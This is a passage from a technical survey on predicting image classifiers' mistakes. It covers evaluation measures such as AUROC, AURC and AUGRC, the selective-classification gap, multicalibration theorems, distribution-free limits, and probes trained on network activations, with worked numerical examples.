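$$\frac{1}{N}\int_u^1 \frac{dc}{c} = \frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{1}{u}$$

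A mistake 1% of the way down therefore costs 6.6 times as much as one halfway down. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted mistakes by *all* predictions, which they call the generalised risk. The area under its curve is AUGRC, and a mistake then contributes $(1-u)/N$. The mistake near the top now costs only about twice as much as the one in the middle. AUGRC is the average chance that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. When every prediction counts simply as right or wrong, it can be written in terms of the classifier's accuracy $a$:

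$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For a single classifier, $a$ is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC rank error predictors in the same order. AURC can rank them differently. For example, two error predictors might each sort the same 1,000 predictions, two of them mistakes, from most to least trusted. The first puts both mistakes halfway down the list, and the second puts them at positions 50 and 990. The second has a slightly higher AUROC (0.52 against 0.50) but more than twice the AURC (0.0030 against 0.0014), because of the mistake near the top.

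All five measures can be computed for the example of 10,000 predictions:

| Measure | Random order | Two-level confidence | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Precision-recall area (higher is better) | 0.058 | 0.31 | 1 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.0017 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.0017 |

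The choice of measure can decide which method ranks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the ranking substantially on five of them. AURC gives extra weight to confident mistakes, which may suit a system in which those mistakes do the most harm. But this logarithmic weight follows from how the curve is calculated and isn't based on an estimate of that harm.

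### Holding confidence fixed

The two-level score gives all 9,000 confident predictions the same rank, although they include 31% of the mistakes. A probe that only recomputed the two levels would have the same AUROC of 0.81 and would also fail to separate mistakes from correct predictions within the confident group. A signal with an AUROC of 0.70 inside that group would add information, and using it to break the ties there would raise the overall AUROC to 0.87. A test has to hold confidence fixed to distinguish such a signal from a probe that only recomputes confidence.

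One way is to compute the AUROC separately within bands of similar confidence. In the example, a probe that recomputes confidence then scores 0.5 in both groups. Real confidence scores vary continuously, so the bands have to be narrow. Kalita and Singh found that the margin still had an AUROC of 0.773 among predictions with at least 90% confidence. A probe that scored 0.75 on those predictions might have found nothing beyond the margin. But narrow bands contain few mistakes. This one held about 600 images per run with only 15 mistakes, so a single run's AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.08.

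The other way is to train one model to predict mistakes from confidence alone and another from confidence and the new signal together, then compare them on held-out data to measure what the signal adds. This comparison uses every mistake, including those in sparse confidence bands. If the confidence-only model isn't flexible enough, the new signal may seem useful only because it corrects a poor fit. For a claim about representations, the first model should get all the logits.

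Kalita and Singh used both tests to study whether predictions that stay the same under small changes to the image are more likely to be right. They applied six such changes to each image, including a slight blur and a rotation of two degrees. They combined the share of changes that did not alter the predicted class with the amount by which the confidence moved. On the four networks above, this combined score alone had an AUROC of 0.819, lower than the 0.876 for plain confidence.

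The movement of the logits and the share of unchanged predictions added almost no information beyond the margin. Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each run into ten bands by margin and measured how well each signal separated right from wrong predictions within a band. Logit movement had an average AUROC of 0.515 over 84 runs, which also included vision transformers. The share of unchanged predictions did little better, at 0.535. Adding both signals to a model trained on the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003. The changes moved the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images by similar amounts, and the predictions that flipped were mostly those with small margins.

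They also prove a general condition for this kind of redundancy. If the movement of the logits is independent of correctness given the original logits, no score that combines the movement with the original logits can have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the original logits alone. The same holds for any extra measurement, including a hidden representation. The test within margin bands only approximates this condition, because two images with the same margin can have different logits.

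How much a signal adds to confidence can also depend on the data used to fit the combination. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise. Adding the consistency signals raised the AUROC by 0.13 when they fitted the combination on labelled images with the same corruption, but by only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images alone. A deployed system rarely has labelled examples of the next distribution shift, so the smaller gain is usually the relevant one.

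Shin and Kim found the same kind of redundancy in scores computed from the representation. They measured how unusual an image's features are in directions that vary little across the training set. Comparing the image only with training images of its predicted class, rather than with the whole training set, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

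### The selective-classification gap

The distance between a real ranking and the oracle has several possible causes, and a better error predictor can remove only some of them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) separates these causes. The oracle accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one, so if the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, the oracle's accuracy is 1 up to a coverage of $a$ and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The selective-classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is the oracle's accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. In the example, the oracle is 100% accurate at 90% coverage and the two-level score is 98% accurate, so the gap is 2 percentage points. The average gap over all coverages equals the excess AURC.

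Rabanser and Papernot give an upper limit for the measured gap, made of five terms:

$$\hat\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

For two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that class 1 is correct for input $x$, and $\eta_h(x)$ the probability that the classifier's prediction is correct. $A_c$ is the set of inputs the system accepts, and $A_c^*$ is a set of the same size containing the inputs with the highest $\eta_h$.

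| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | $E[1-\max(\eta, 1-\eta) \mid A_c]$ | Mistakes that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs |
| Approximation error | $E[\max(\eta, 1-\eta)-\eta_h \mid A_c]$ | Extra mistakes made by the actual classifier |
| Ranking error | $E[\eta_h \mid A_c^*]-E[\eta_h \mid A_c]$ | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs |
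| Statistical noise | $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | Chance variation in a test set of $n$ examples, where $C$ is a constant and $\delta$ the accepted risk that the limit fails |
| Miscellaneous | No single formula | Mainly imperfect training and distribution shift |

The formula for approximation error above follows Rabanser and Papernot's description of the term rather than their formula, $E[|\eta_h-\eta| \mid A_c]$, which would be zero for any input assigned to class 1, even if class 1 were the less likely answer. With the corrected formula, the first two terms add up to the expected error rate among accepted predictions, and the true gap cannot exceed that rate. The ranking term therefore overlaps with the first two, so the terms are not separate shares of the gap.

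The ranking error is the part of the gap that a better error predictor can reduce. Suppose each unconfident prediction in the example has a 60% chance of being right. If every confident prediction has a 98% chance, the ranking error at 90% coverage is zero, and no error predictor can be expected to reduce the 2-point gap. If instead the inputs determine which 8,820 of the confident predictions are right and which 180 are wrong, the best 9,000 predictions to accept are those 8,820 and any 180 unconfident ones. Their expected accuracy is 99.2%, so the ranking error is 1.2 points. Because $\eta_h$ depends on the whole input, the information needed to remove this error may be in the image but nowhere in the network.

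Calibration does little to improve the ranking of predictions by confidence. A correction that only stretches or compresses the confidence scale leaves the predictions in the same order, so the system accepts the same ones at a given coverage. Temperature scaling, however, can make two predictions swap places when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one input with logits (−2, −3, −3) and another with (0, −0.1, −3). The first has the higher confidence at the normal temperature, 57.6% against 51.2%. Dividing all logits by 3 reverses the order, with 41.1% for the first and 42.8% for the second. Such swaps require particular patterns of logits and have little effect overall. Some other corrections tend to make the ranking worse, including histogram binning, which gives many predictions the same confidence.

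Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100. They compared plain confidence and temperature scaling with two methods that change how the classifier is built. Self-adaptive training adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training, and a deep ensemble here averages five networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis that includes the study, gives these figures for the average gap, followed by the expected calibration error:

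| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by a quarter. But ensembles and self-adaptive training also change the classifier's answers, and excess AURC depends partly on accuracy, so the table doesn't show how much of their benefit came from a better ranking.

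Rabanser and Papernot conclude that "feature-aware" calibrators, which compute a new confidence from the representation, can improve the ranking. Their most direct evidence comes from a small network that used the 512 penultimate features of a ResNet-18 to predict whether the classifier was wrong. They compared the network's squared error with that of the classifier's own error estimate, one minus its confidence. On CIFAR-10, the network's advantage changed little after the first round of training. It grew considerably on CIFAR-100 and even more on Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes. Both increases appeared with plain and temperature-scaled confidence.

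The result suggests that a representation can be useful when there are many classes that are hard to separate, but it does not show that the representation improves the ranking, because better calibration alone can reduce squared error. Suppose a classifier assigns 99% confidence to every prediction and is right 80% of the time. Replacing its implied 1% chance of error with a constant 20% reduces the squared error from 0.196 to 0.160, but a constant cannot rank the predictions. Rabanser and Papernot also did not compare their network with one trained on the logits, so the improvement may not have required the representation.

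Their other experiments support the remaining terms. Larger networks had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower on the CIFAR images whose labels people disagreed about most. The gap widened as CIFAR-10 images became more corrupted, and it was also wider when a cancer classifier was tested on images from a different hospital.

### How often do newer scores beat plain confidence?

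On ordinary test data, other scores rarely predict errors better than the classifier's own softmax confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran a large image-classification benchmark in which plain softmax confidence did best overall. Bernhardt et al. (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, found that none of the scores they tested consistently beat it on medical images, and that a score could become better at detecting unfamiliar inputs without becoming better at detecting mistakes. *ImageNet-OOD* similarly reports that complex detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which had looked superior, did about as well as plain confidence, or worse, when researchers judged them on the classifier's failures.

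*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana et al., 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables and found that none was clearly best. The best choice depended on the user's goal, such as a low error rate or good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

More recent results are similar. In the 2026 comparison by Kalita and Singh, plain confidence or the margin came first on three of the four datasets with the networks described above, and entropy was slightly ahead on the fourth, a set of retinal scans. The clearest exception came from 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, where averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. This requires several runs of the network per image but doesn't use any hidden representation.

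A second score can help more when some inputs are foreign, meaning they belong to none of the classes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if its familiarity and confidence scores each pass a threshold. On a standard benchmark, the familiarity score helped noticeably when the foreign images were very different from the training data, but marginally when they were similar. One of their two main measures uses whichever pair of thresholds works best on the test data, so adding a second score can never lower it. The marginal gains are therefore weak evidence that the second score helps, and the larger gains mostly concern foreign inputs rather than ordinary mistakes.

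Many of these benchmarks test whether a new score can replace confidence, but a score that fails this test may still be useful alongside confidence. Shin and Kim report that existing feature-space scores do worse than confidence when used alone. When they combined their own feature-space score with confidence, the result matched or beat confidence alone on excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data. The gain was larger when confidence was worse at ranking mistakes. For two versions of ViT-B/16, the combination added 0.42 percentage points of AUROC to the one with weaker confidence ranking and 0.08 to the other.

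## When a representation can reveal errors that the output hides

A classifier's confidence is one number computed from the hundreds in its representation, so a score based on the representation could add information that confidence leaves out. That information may or may not be related to the classifier's mistakes.

### One number from many features

Take the toy classifier from the first section and remove the fox, leaving cat with the weight vector (2, 0) and dog with (1, 1). The margin of cat over dog is then $h_1 - h_2$, the first feature minus the second, and the confidence in "cat" is

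$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_1-h_2)}}$$

Photographs at (2, 1) and (5, 4) both have a margin of 1 and a confidence of 73.1%, although their representations are far apart. Confidence rises fastest in the direction of its gradient, here (1, −1), and stays the same along (1, 1), which is at right angles to the gradient.

Suppose half the photographs with this confidence lie at (2, 1), where "cat" is right 90% of the time, and half lie at (5, 4), where it is right 56% of the time. The average accuracy is 73%, so the classifier is calibrated, but the sum of the two features separates the more reliable predictions from the less reliable ones. If "cat" were right 73% of the time at both points, the photographs would lie in the same places, but the sum would not help predict errors.

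With more than two classes, the direction that confidence ignores changes from place to place. The gradient of the confidence in class $i$ is

$$\nabla_h\, p_i = p_i\Big(w_i - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big)$$

When the fox class is added back to the toy classifier, cat and fox tie at (5, 4), and the confidence there falls to 42%. At (2, 1), the ignored direction is now about (1, 0.92). A short step in that direction, to (2.1, 1.092), leaves the confidence at 70.5%, but a step twenty times as long, to (4, 2.84), lowers it to 67.7%.

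Shin and Kim apply this argument to ViT-B/16. At any representation, a small step along the gradient changes the confidence, while small steps in the other 767 independent directions barely affect it. A signal that adds information beyond the confidence must vary in those directions. Shin and Kim point out that this is necessary but not sufficient, because much of the variation there may reflect features such as a photograph's background. They also expect ordinary training to concentrate class information in the directions the last layer uses, which is why their detector, CANARY, relies on the low-variation directions from the previous section.

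### Forty mistakes in one region

The calibrated classifier from the first section makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence. Suppose the representations of 100 of the inputs lie in one region, and those 100 inputs account for 40 of the mistakes.

| Group | Predictions | Mistakes | Error rate implied by confidence | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 100 | 40 | 5% | 40% |
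| Outside the region | 900 | 10 | 5% | 1.1% |

An error predictor that uses only the confidence gives every prediction a 5% chance of being wrong. Its mean squared error is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 0.0475. One that also uses the region can estimate 40% inside it and 1.1% outside, which lowers the mean squared error to about 0.034.

Using the region also improves the ranking. Confidence is the same for all 1,000 predictions, so its AUROC is 0.5. If each mistake is paired with each correct prediction, the mistake is inside the region and the correct prediction is outside it in 75% of pairs. Another 24% of pairs are ties, which count half, so the region's AUROC is 0.87.

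Perez-Lebel and colleagues study the quantity behind this improvement, the grouping loss. It is the cost of giving the same confidence to predictions whose true chances of being right differ. Let $q(x)$ be the true chance that the prediction for $x$ is right, and $S$ the confidence. For squared error, the grouping loss is the average variance of $q$ among predictions with equal confidence. Any division of the inputs into regions $R$ splits it into two parts:

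$$E[\text{Var}(q \mid S)] = E\big[\text{Var}(E[q \mid S, R] \mid S)\big] + E[\text{Var}(q \mid S, R)]$$

The first part of the grouping loss comes from differences between regions and can be estimated from labelled data. In the example it is 0.0475 − 0.0339 = 0.0136. The second part comes from differences within regions, which remain hidden. The first part is therefore a lower bound on the grouping loss, and using finer regions can raise it.

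In practice, researchers have to group predictions into bands of similar confidence, which can create false differences in accuracy between regions. Suppose half the predictions in a band have a confidence of 91% and half have 99%, and both figures are accurate. A region with mostly 91% predictions will look less accurate than the rest of its band, although the confidence scores already account for the difference. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated this effect and subtracted it, and still found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably under distribution shift.

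### When can anything beat the self-estimate?

The example assumes that someone has found the region. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove what must be true of a classifier for a second model to predict its losses better than the classifier's own probabilities do.

The two classes are labelled 0 and 1, and $p(x)$ is the classifier's probability of class 1. A loss $\ell(y, p)$ measures how bad the prediction $p$ is when the true label is $y$. The squared loss, for example, is $(y-p)^2$. If class 1 occurred with probability $p$, the expected squared loss would be $p(1-p)$. This is the classifier's self-estimate of its loss, written $H(p)$, and it requires no extra training. At $p = 0.95$ it is 0.0475.

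A loss predictor, LP, is any other function that estimates the loss. Its advantage is the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error of the self-estimate:

$$\text{adv}(\text{LP}) = E\big[(\ell - H(p))^2\big] - E\big[(\ell - \text{LP})^2\big]$$

Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of loss predictor by the information each receives.

| Level | Information used | What an advantage reveals |
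|---|---|---|
| Output only | The probability $p(x)$ | A calibration failure |
| Input | The probability and the input's features | A multicalibration failure |
| Representation | The probability, the features and a representation | A multicalibration failure that may be visible only in the representation |

An advantage at the first level need not improve the ranking, as the constant 20% error estimate in the previous section showed.

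Multicalibration is a stricter form of calibration. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the whole population but not for a small group of patients with a certain medical history. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 as a fairness requirement. It demands calibration within every subgroup in a large collection, as well as overall. Gollakota and colleagues measure the failure with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of weight functions $c$, whose values lie between −1 and 1:

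$$\text{MCE}(\mathcal{C}, p) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big|\,E[(y - p(x))\,c(x)]\,\big|$$

If $c$ is 1 inside a subgroup and 0 elsewhere, the expression inside the bars is the subgroup's average miscalibration multiplied by its share of the data. For the region above, let $y = 1$ mean that the prediction is right and let $p$ be the confidence. The expression is then 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.95) = −0.035, a violation of size 0.035. The weights can depend on anything the loss predictor receives, including the representation.

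The theorem connects advantage to multicalibration error. It covers proper losses, meaning those whose expected value is lowest when $p$ is the true probability. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of candidate loss predictors, and let $\mathcal{C}$ contain the weight $(f - H(p))\,H'(p)$ for each $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. The derivative $H'(p)$ equals $\ell(1,p) - \ell(0,p)$, the difference that the label makes to the loss. Then

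$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\text{LP} \in \mathcal{F}} \text{adv}(\text{LP}) \;\le\; \text{MCE}(\mathcal{C}, p) \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_{\text{LP} \in \mathcal{F}'} \text{adv}(\text{LP})}$$

where $\mathcal{F}'$ also includes predictors that start from the self-estimate and move part of the way towards a member of $\mathcal{F}$, or away from it.

The proof is short. For a proper loss, the self-estimate misses the actual loss by $r = (y-p)H'(p)$. Let $\delta = \text{LP} - H(p)$ be the change that the loss predictor makes to the self-estimate. Expanding the squares in the definition of advantage gives

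$$\text{adv}(\text{LP}) = 2E[\delta r] - E[\delta^2] \le 2E\big[(y-p)\,\delta H'(p)\big]$$

The last expectation is a multicalibration error with weight $\delta H'(p)$. An advantage of $\alpha$ therefore requires a multicalibration error of at least $\alpha/2$. Conversely, suppose some $\delta$ with values between −1 and 1 makes this expectation equal to $\beta > 0$. Then the loss predictor $H(p) + \beta\delta$ has an advantage of at least $2\beta^2 - \beta^2 = \beta^2$.

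Rabanser and Papernot restate the theorem for the 0–1 error, which is the failure indicator from the first section. They use this version to link the selective-classification gap to how well a model can predict its own mistakes. In the region example, the advantage for this error is 0.0136. Up to sign, the theorem weights each prediction by the change in its estimated error, which is +0.35 inside the region and −0.039 outside. With these weights, the multicalibration error is also 0.0136, which lies between the theorem's bounds of 0.0068 and 0.117.

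Those limits are far apart. A multicalibration error of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01, which could be hard to detect with the few dozen held-out mistakes that many studies have.

### A successful probe means an improvable classifier

Some networks use the same late-layer representation to predict both the class and the expected loss. Gollakota and colleagues conclude from the theorem that either the loss prediction barely beats the self-estimate or the class prediction could be improved. The same applies to a probe trained later on a frozen classifier. If the probe beats the self-estimate, someone could use what it has learned to improve the classifier's probabilities.

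In the region example, the improvement would lower the confidence inside the region from 95% to 60% and raise it outside to 98.9%. Confidence alone would then predict the mistakes as well as a separate error predictor based on the region. The classifier would still choose the same classes and so make the same 50 mistakes, but it would no longer be confident about the 40 in the region.

One plausible reason a probe can make such an improvement on a well-trained classifier is that the two learn from different data. The probe learns from held-out mistakes, whereas the classifier's last layer learned from training examples, nearly all of which the network classifies correctly. A region of the representation that is unreliable on new inputs may therefore have looked reliable during training.

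A network's own representation also contains no information that is absent from its input. A sufficiently powerful model could recompute the representation from the input, so the benefit of reading it directly is that a small probe can find what would otherwise take a large network. Gollakota and colleagues contrast this with external representations, which come from another model or from people. For example, a hospital might combine a purchased X-ray classifier with its patients' medical histories, which can reveal mistakes that no analysis of the X-ray or the classifier could.

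Gollakota and colleagues tested the link between advantage and multicalibration on two tables of customer data, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They trained six kinds of classifier: naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks. They measured calibration error in 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, and used the worst subgroup's error as the multicalibration error. Four kinds of loss predictor, including decision trees and a neural network, estimated each classifier's squared loss from the input features and the predicted probability.

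All four kinds of loss predictor had a larger advantage on classifiers with a higher multicalibration error. For the poorly calibrated classifiers (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees), the advantage was also larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

These results fit the theorem but are weak evidence that probing representations helps. None of the loss predictors used a hidden layer. Their largest advantages were on classifiers that were poorly calibrated overall, where a correction based on the output alone might have given much of the same gain. They had almost no advantage on the neural network, the classifier most like those in the rest of the literature.

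### The blind spot at one half

When a classifier outputs a probability of one half, its squared loss is 0.25 whichever label is correct. Its self-estimate is also 0.25, so no loss predictor can beat it. Gollakota and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that outputs one half for every input. Its self-estimate is exact even if every label is 1, in which case the model is very poorly calibrated.

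In the theorem, this blind spot is the point where $H'(p) = 0$. For squared loss, $H'(p) = 1 - 2p$, which is −0.9 at a probability of 0.95 and −0.1 at 0.55. The advantage is proportional to the square of this number, so the same difference in reliability between two regions produces an advantage 81 times larger at 0.95 than at 0.55. A two-class study that measured success by how well it predicted squared loss could therefore wrongly conclude that borderline mistakes are much less predictable than confident ones.

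The 0–1 error has no such blind spot, because flipping the label always changes it. Suppose a two-class model makes 100 predictions at 50%, and those in one half of representation space are all right while those in the other half are all wrong. This split does not help a loss predictor predict the squared loss. But an error predictor that distinguishes the two halves can identify every mistake, which reduces its squared error in predicting the 0–1 error from 0.25 to zero. Gollakota and colleagues suggest another remedy, predicting several losses with blind spots in different places.

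### Mistakes to flip and mistakes nobody can predict

Anyone who could identify those two halves could correct the mistakes instead of just flagging them. In a two-class task, a wrong prediction has only one alternative, so switching every answer in the half where all predictions are wrong would make them all right. Switching also reduces errors in any region where more than half the predictions are wrong. For example, it would lower a 70% error rate to 30%.

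In the workshop talk *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees*, Sammut (2025) gives an example in which a misplaced boundary creates such a region. Inputs are single numbers, centred on −1 for class 0 and on 1 for class 1. If the two classes are equally common and equally spread out, the best boundary is at 0, but the classifier's boundary is at 0.5. Between 0 and 0.5, the classifier predicts class 0 although class 1 is more likely. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a mistake rises from 50% at 0 to 73% just below 0.5. Switching the predictions in this strip moves the boundary to 0.

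In the region with 40 mistakes in 100 predictions, switching the answers would produce 60 mistakes. An error predictor can still usefully send these predictions to a person, but it can't correct them. With more than two classes, even a region with 70% mistakes may be impossible to correct, because the predicted class, "cat", could be right 30% of the time and each of seven other classes only 10%.

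Nobody can predict mistakes that come from pure ambiguity. If every prediction in a borderline group has a 55% chance of being right, the mistakes are random, as in the 95% example in the first section, and no error predictor has an expected AUROC above 0.5 on that group.

A failed search for a signal does not prove that mistakes are of this kind. Gopalan and Hu point out that a model can have a high loss because the labels are truly random, or because they follow a rule too complex for the model to learn. The loss looks the same in both cases, and nobody observes the true probability for an input, only its label. A larger probe, another layer or another network might find a pattern the first probe missed.

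### What is provable about a single input?

An error predictor may estimate a 40% chance of error for a particular photograph, but no one can give a precise guarantee of that estimate's accuracy without making assumptions about the data. Barber (2020) proves this in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* for the chance that a yes-or-no label is "yes" for a given input. The result applies to error prediction if the label records whether a frozen classifier is wrong.

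Barber considers methods that take $n$ labelled examples and return an interval for this chance. An interval is valid at the 90% level if, for every possible distribution of the data, it contains the true chance for a new input at least 90% of the time. Barber shows that when every exact input has probability zero, a valid interval must also contain the new label, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. Its average length therefore has a lower bound that does not depend on $n$.

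Two imaginary classifiers show why more data doesn't help. The first has a 5% chance of error on every input. The second is certain to be wrong on 5% of inputs, scattered without any pattern, and certain to be right on the rest. If no input appears twice, the two produce data that look exactly the same, so a method that has to be valid for both cannot give a narrow interval around 5% for an input's chance of error.

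By Barber's formula, if every input has a 5% chance of error, a valid 90% interval must be at least 25 percentage points long on average, even with unlimited data. If every input has a 50% chance of error, the minimum is 90 points. Barber also constructs intervals that come close to the minimum when the chances of error can be estimated well.

The theorem shows that, without assumptions, nobody can prove from the data that an error predictor's estimate for a single photograph is accurate. The estimate may still be accurate, and the predictor can still rank predictions well.

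A common assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar chances of error. Sammut objects that the chance of error usually jumps at the classifier's decision boundary. In the example with the boundary at 0.5, the chance of error drops from 73% just below it to 27% just above. The chance is continuous there only if the classifier's boundary is also the best possible one. This problem seems solvable, because we know where the jump is. Sammut also shows that within each predicted class the chance of error is as smooth as the label probability, so a method could treat the classes separately. It is harder to establish whether label probabilities are smooth across real photographs.

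Guarantees for whole regions don't need this assumption. Sammut divides the inputs into a fixed, finite set of regions and counts the mistakes among the labelled examples in each. If a region contains $N$ examples and a share $\hat\eta$ of them are mistakes, a valid interval for its error rate is

$$\hat\eta \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the interval misses the true rate. At $\alpha$ = 5%, the earlier region with 40 mistakes in 100 predictions has an interval from 26% to 54%. The 900 predictions outside have one from 0 to 5.6%. The two don't overlap, so the difference between the groups is well established, provided that someone chose the region using other data.

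Smaller regions can describe the errors in more detail but have wider intervals. A region with 10 examples has a margin of error of 43 percentage points on each side.

Sammut tested the method on six network-dataset pairs, forming the regions from the softmax probabilities rather than the hidden representation. For a vision transformer that misclassified about 20% of ImageNet photographs, one region had an interval from 38.8% to 84.6% and another from 0 to 1.3%. In all six tests, the method's AUROC was 0.4 to 2.1 points lower than the best competing score's, but none of the competing scores came with a guarantee.

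## Predictors trained on internal activations

In theory, a second model can predict a classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, but only experiments can show whether one does. Most attempts use the method described in the first section, training a model on the frozen classifier's activations to predict whether each classification is correct. They differ mainly in which examples they train on and how they process the activations beforehand.

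### The supply of mistakes

A classifier makes few mistakes on its own training set, so an error predictor trained on that set has few to learn from. Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, compared correct and wrong predictions for four image classifiers. On its training images, the handwritten-digit classifier made one mistake for every 71 correct predictions. The clothing classifier made one per 38 correct predictions on its training images and one per 13 on its test images. If an error predictor were trained on the clothing classifier's training images, mistakes would be about a third as common in its training data as in use.

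The mistakes a classifier still makes on its training images are also unusual. A large network can memorise many images that it would have misclassified if it had not trained on them, so those it still gets wrong are likely to include odd or mislabelled images.

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, avoided both problems by splitting the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 30,000 for the classifier, 10,000 for the error predictor and 10,000 for tuning. The smaller training set lowered the classifier's accuracy to 90.4%, compared with a reported 92.5% for the same design trained on the full set.

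Held-out data is not always better for training, though. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced an error predictor called ConfidNet and trained it on either the classifier's own training set or a validation set with 10% of the samples. The training set gave better results in five of six tests. For a simple digit classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.573 with the training set and 0.334 with the validation set.

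The explanation is the absolute number of mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.6% of the 45,000 training images and 66.0% of the 5,000 validation images, so it made about 2,000 training mistakes and 1,700 validation mistakes. CIFAR-100 was the only test in which using the validation set gave a better result, and the difference was only 0.002. ConfidNet also learns from correct predictions in a way that a model trained on right-or-wrong labels cannot, so a shortage of mistakes may affect it less.

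### Probes on a single layer

Joung and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on the penultimate representation of each classifier to predict its mistakes. The network had an AUROC of 0.98 for the digits and 0.84–0.86 for three harder datasets. They do not report an AUROC for the classifier's confidence alone, so these results do not show that the representation helped. The predictions the network marked as mistakes had much lower confidence than the others, as one would expect if it had mostly learned to recompute the confidence.

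A purely linear probe can do worse than plain confidence at predicting mistakes, even when the representation it is trained on fully determines the confidence. The two-class toy classifier from the previous section predicts "cat" at (2, 1) and "dog" at (1, 2), with a confidence of 73.1% in both cases. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) gives the first photograph a score of 1 and the second a score of −1. Any linear score that rises with confidence among the "cat" predictions must fall with confidence among the "dog" predictions. The problem is worse with 1,000 classes, because the two highest-scoring classes change from image to image.

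### A classifier at every layer

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by first turning the activations into class probabilities. They attached a linear classifier to each of 17 layers of a frozen image network and trained each classifier to name the object in the picture. With ten classes, this gives 170 probabilities per image. They sorted these so that the first number from every layer belongs to the class the network finally chose, the second to its runner-up, and so on. They then trained a second model, the meta-model, to predict from the 170 numbers whether the network's final prediction was right. For this model, they tried logistic regression and gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

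They ran the experiment once with correct training labels and once with 30% of them replaced by wrong ones. The test labels were correct both times. The table gives the AUROC.

| Error predictor | Correct training labels | 30% wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Boosted trees on the final probabilities | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression on all layers | 0.88 | 0.87 |
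| Boosted trees on all layers | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Adding the earlier layers to the final probabilities raised the model's score by 0.08 with wrong labels, but did not raise it with correct labels. The gain was similar (from 0.77 to 0.84) when the test also included CIFAR-100 images, which belong to none of the classifier's ten classes.

Chen and colleagues also measured which of the 170 numbers the boosted trees relied on. With correct labels, these were mainly the two highest class scores in the final layer, but with wrong labels, the trees used layers 12 to 16 and almost nothing from the final layer. They suggest that the final layer had learned the label errors while earlier layers had kept more reliable features.

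That is plausible, but the added classifiers also had the advantage of learning to name objects from 10,000 images that the original network had never seen, whereas the model limited to the final probabilities used those images only to learn about mistakes. Retraining the last layer on the same images might have brought some of the same improvement. A network trained with 30% of its labels wrong also clearly has probabilities that could be improved, and that is when an error predictor can succeed, according to the theorem by Gollakota and colleagues.

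### Learning the probability of the true class

ConfidNet changes the target instead of the features. A right-or-wrong mark treats all correct predictions alike, whether the classifier barely chose the right class or was sure of it. Corbière and colleagues replace the mark with the true class probability (TCP), the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\text{TCP}(x, y^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid x)$$

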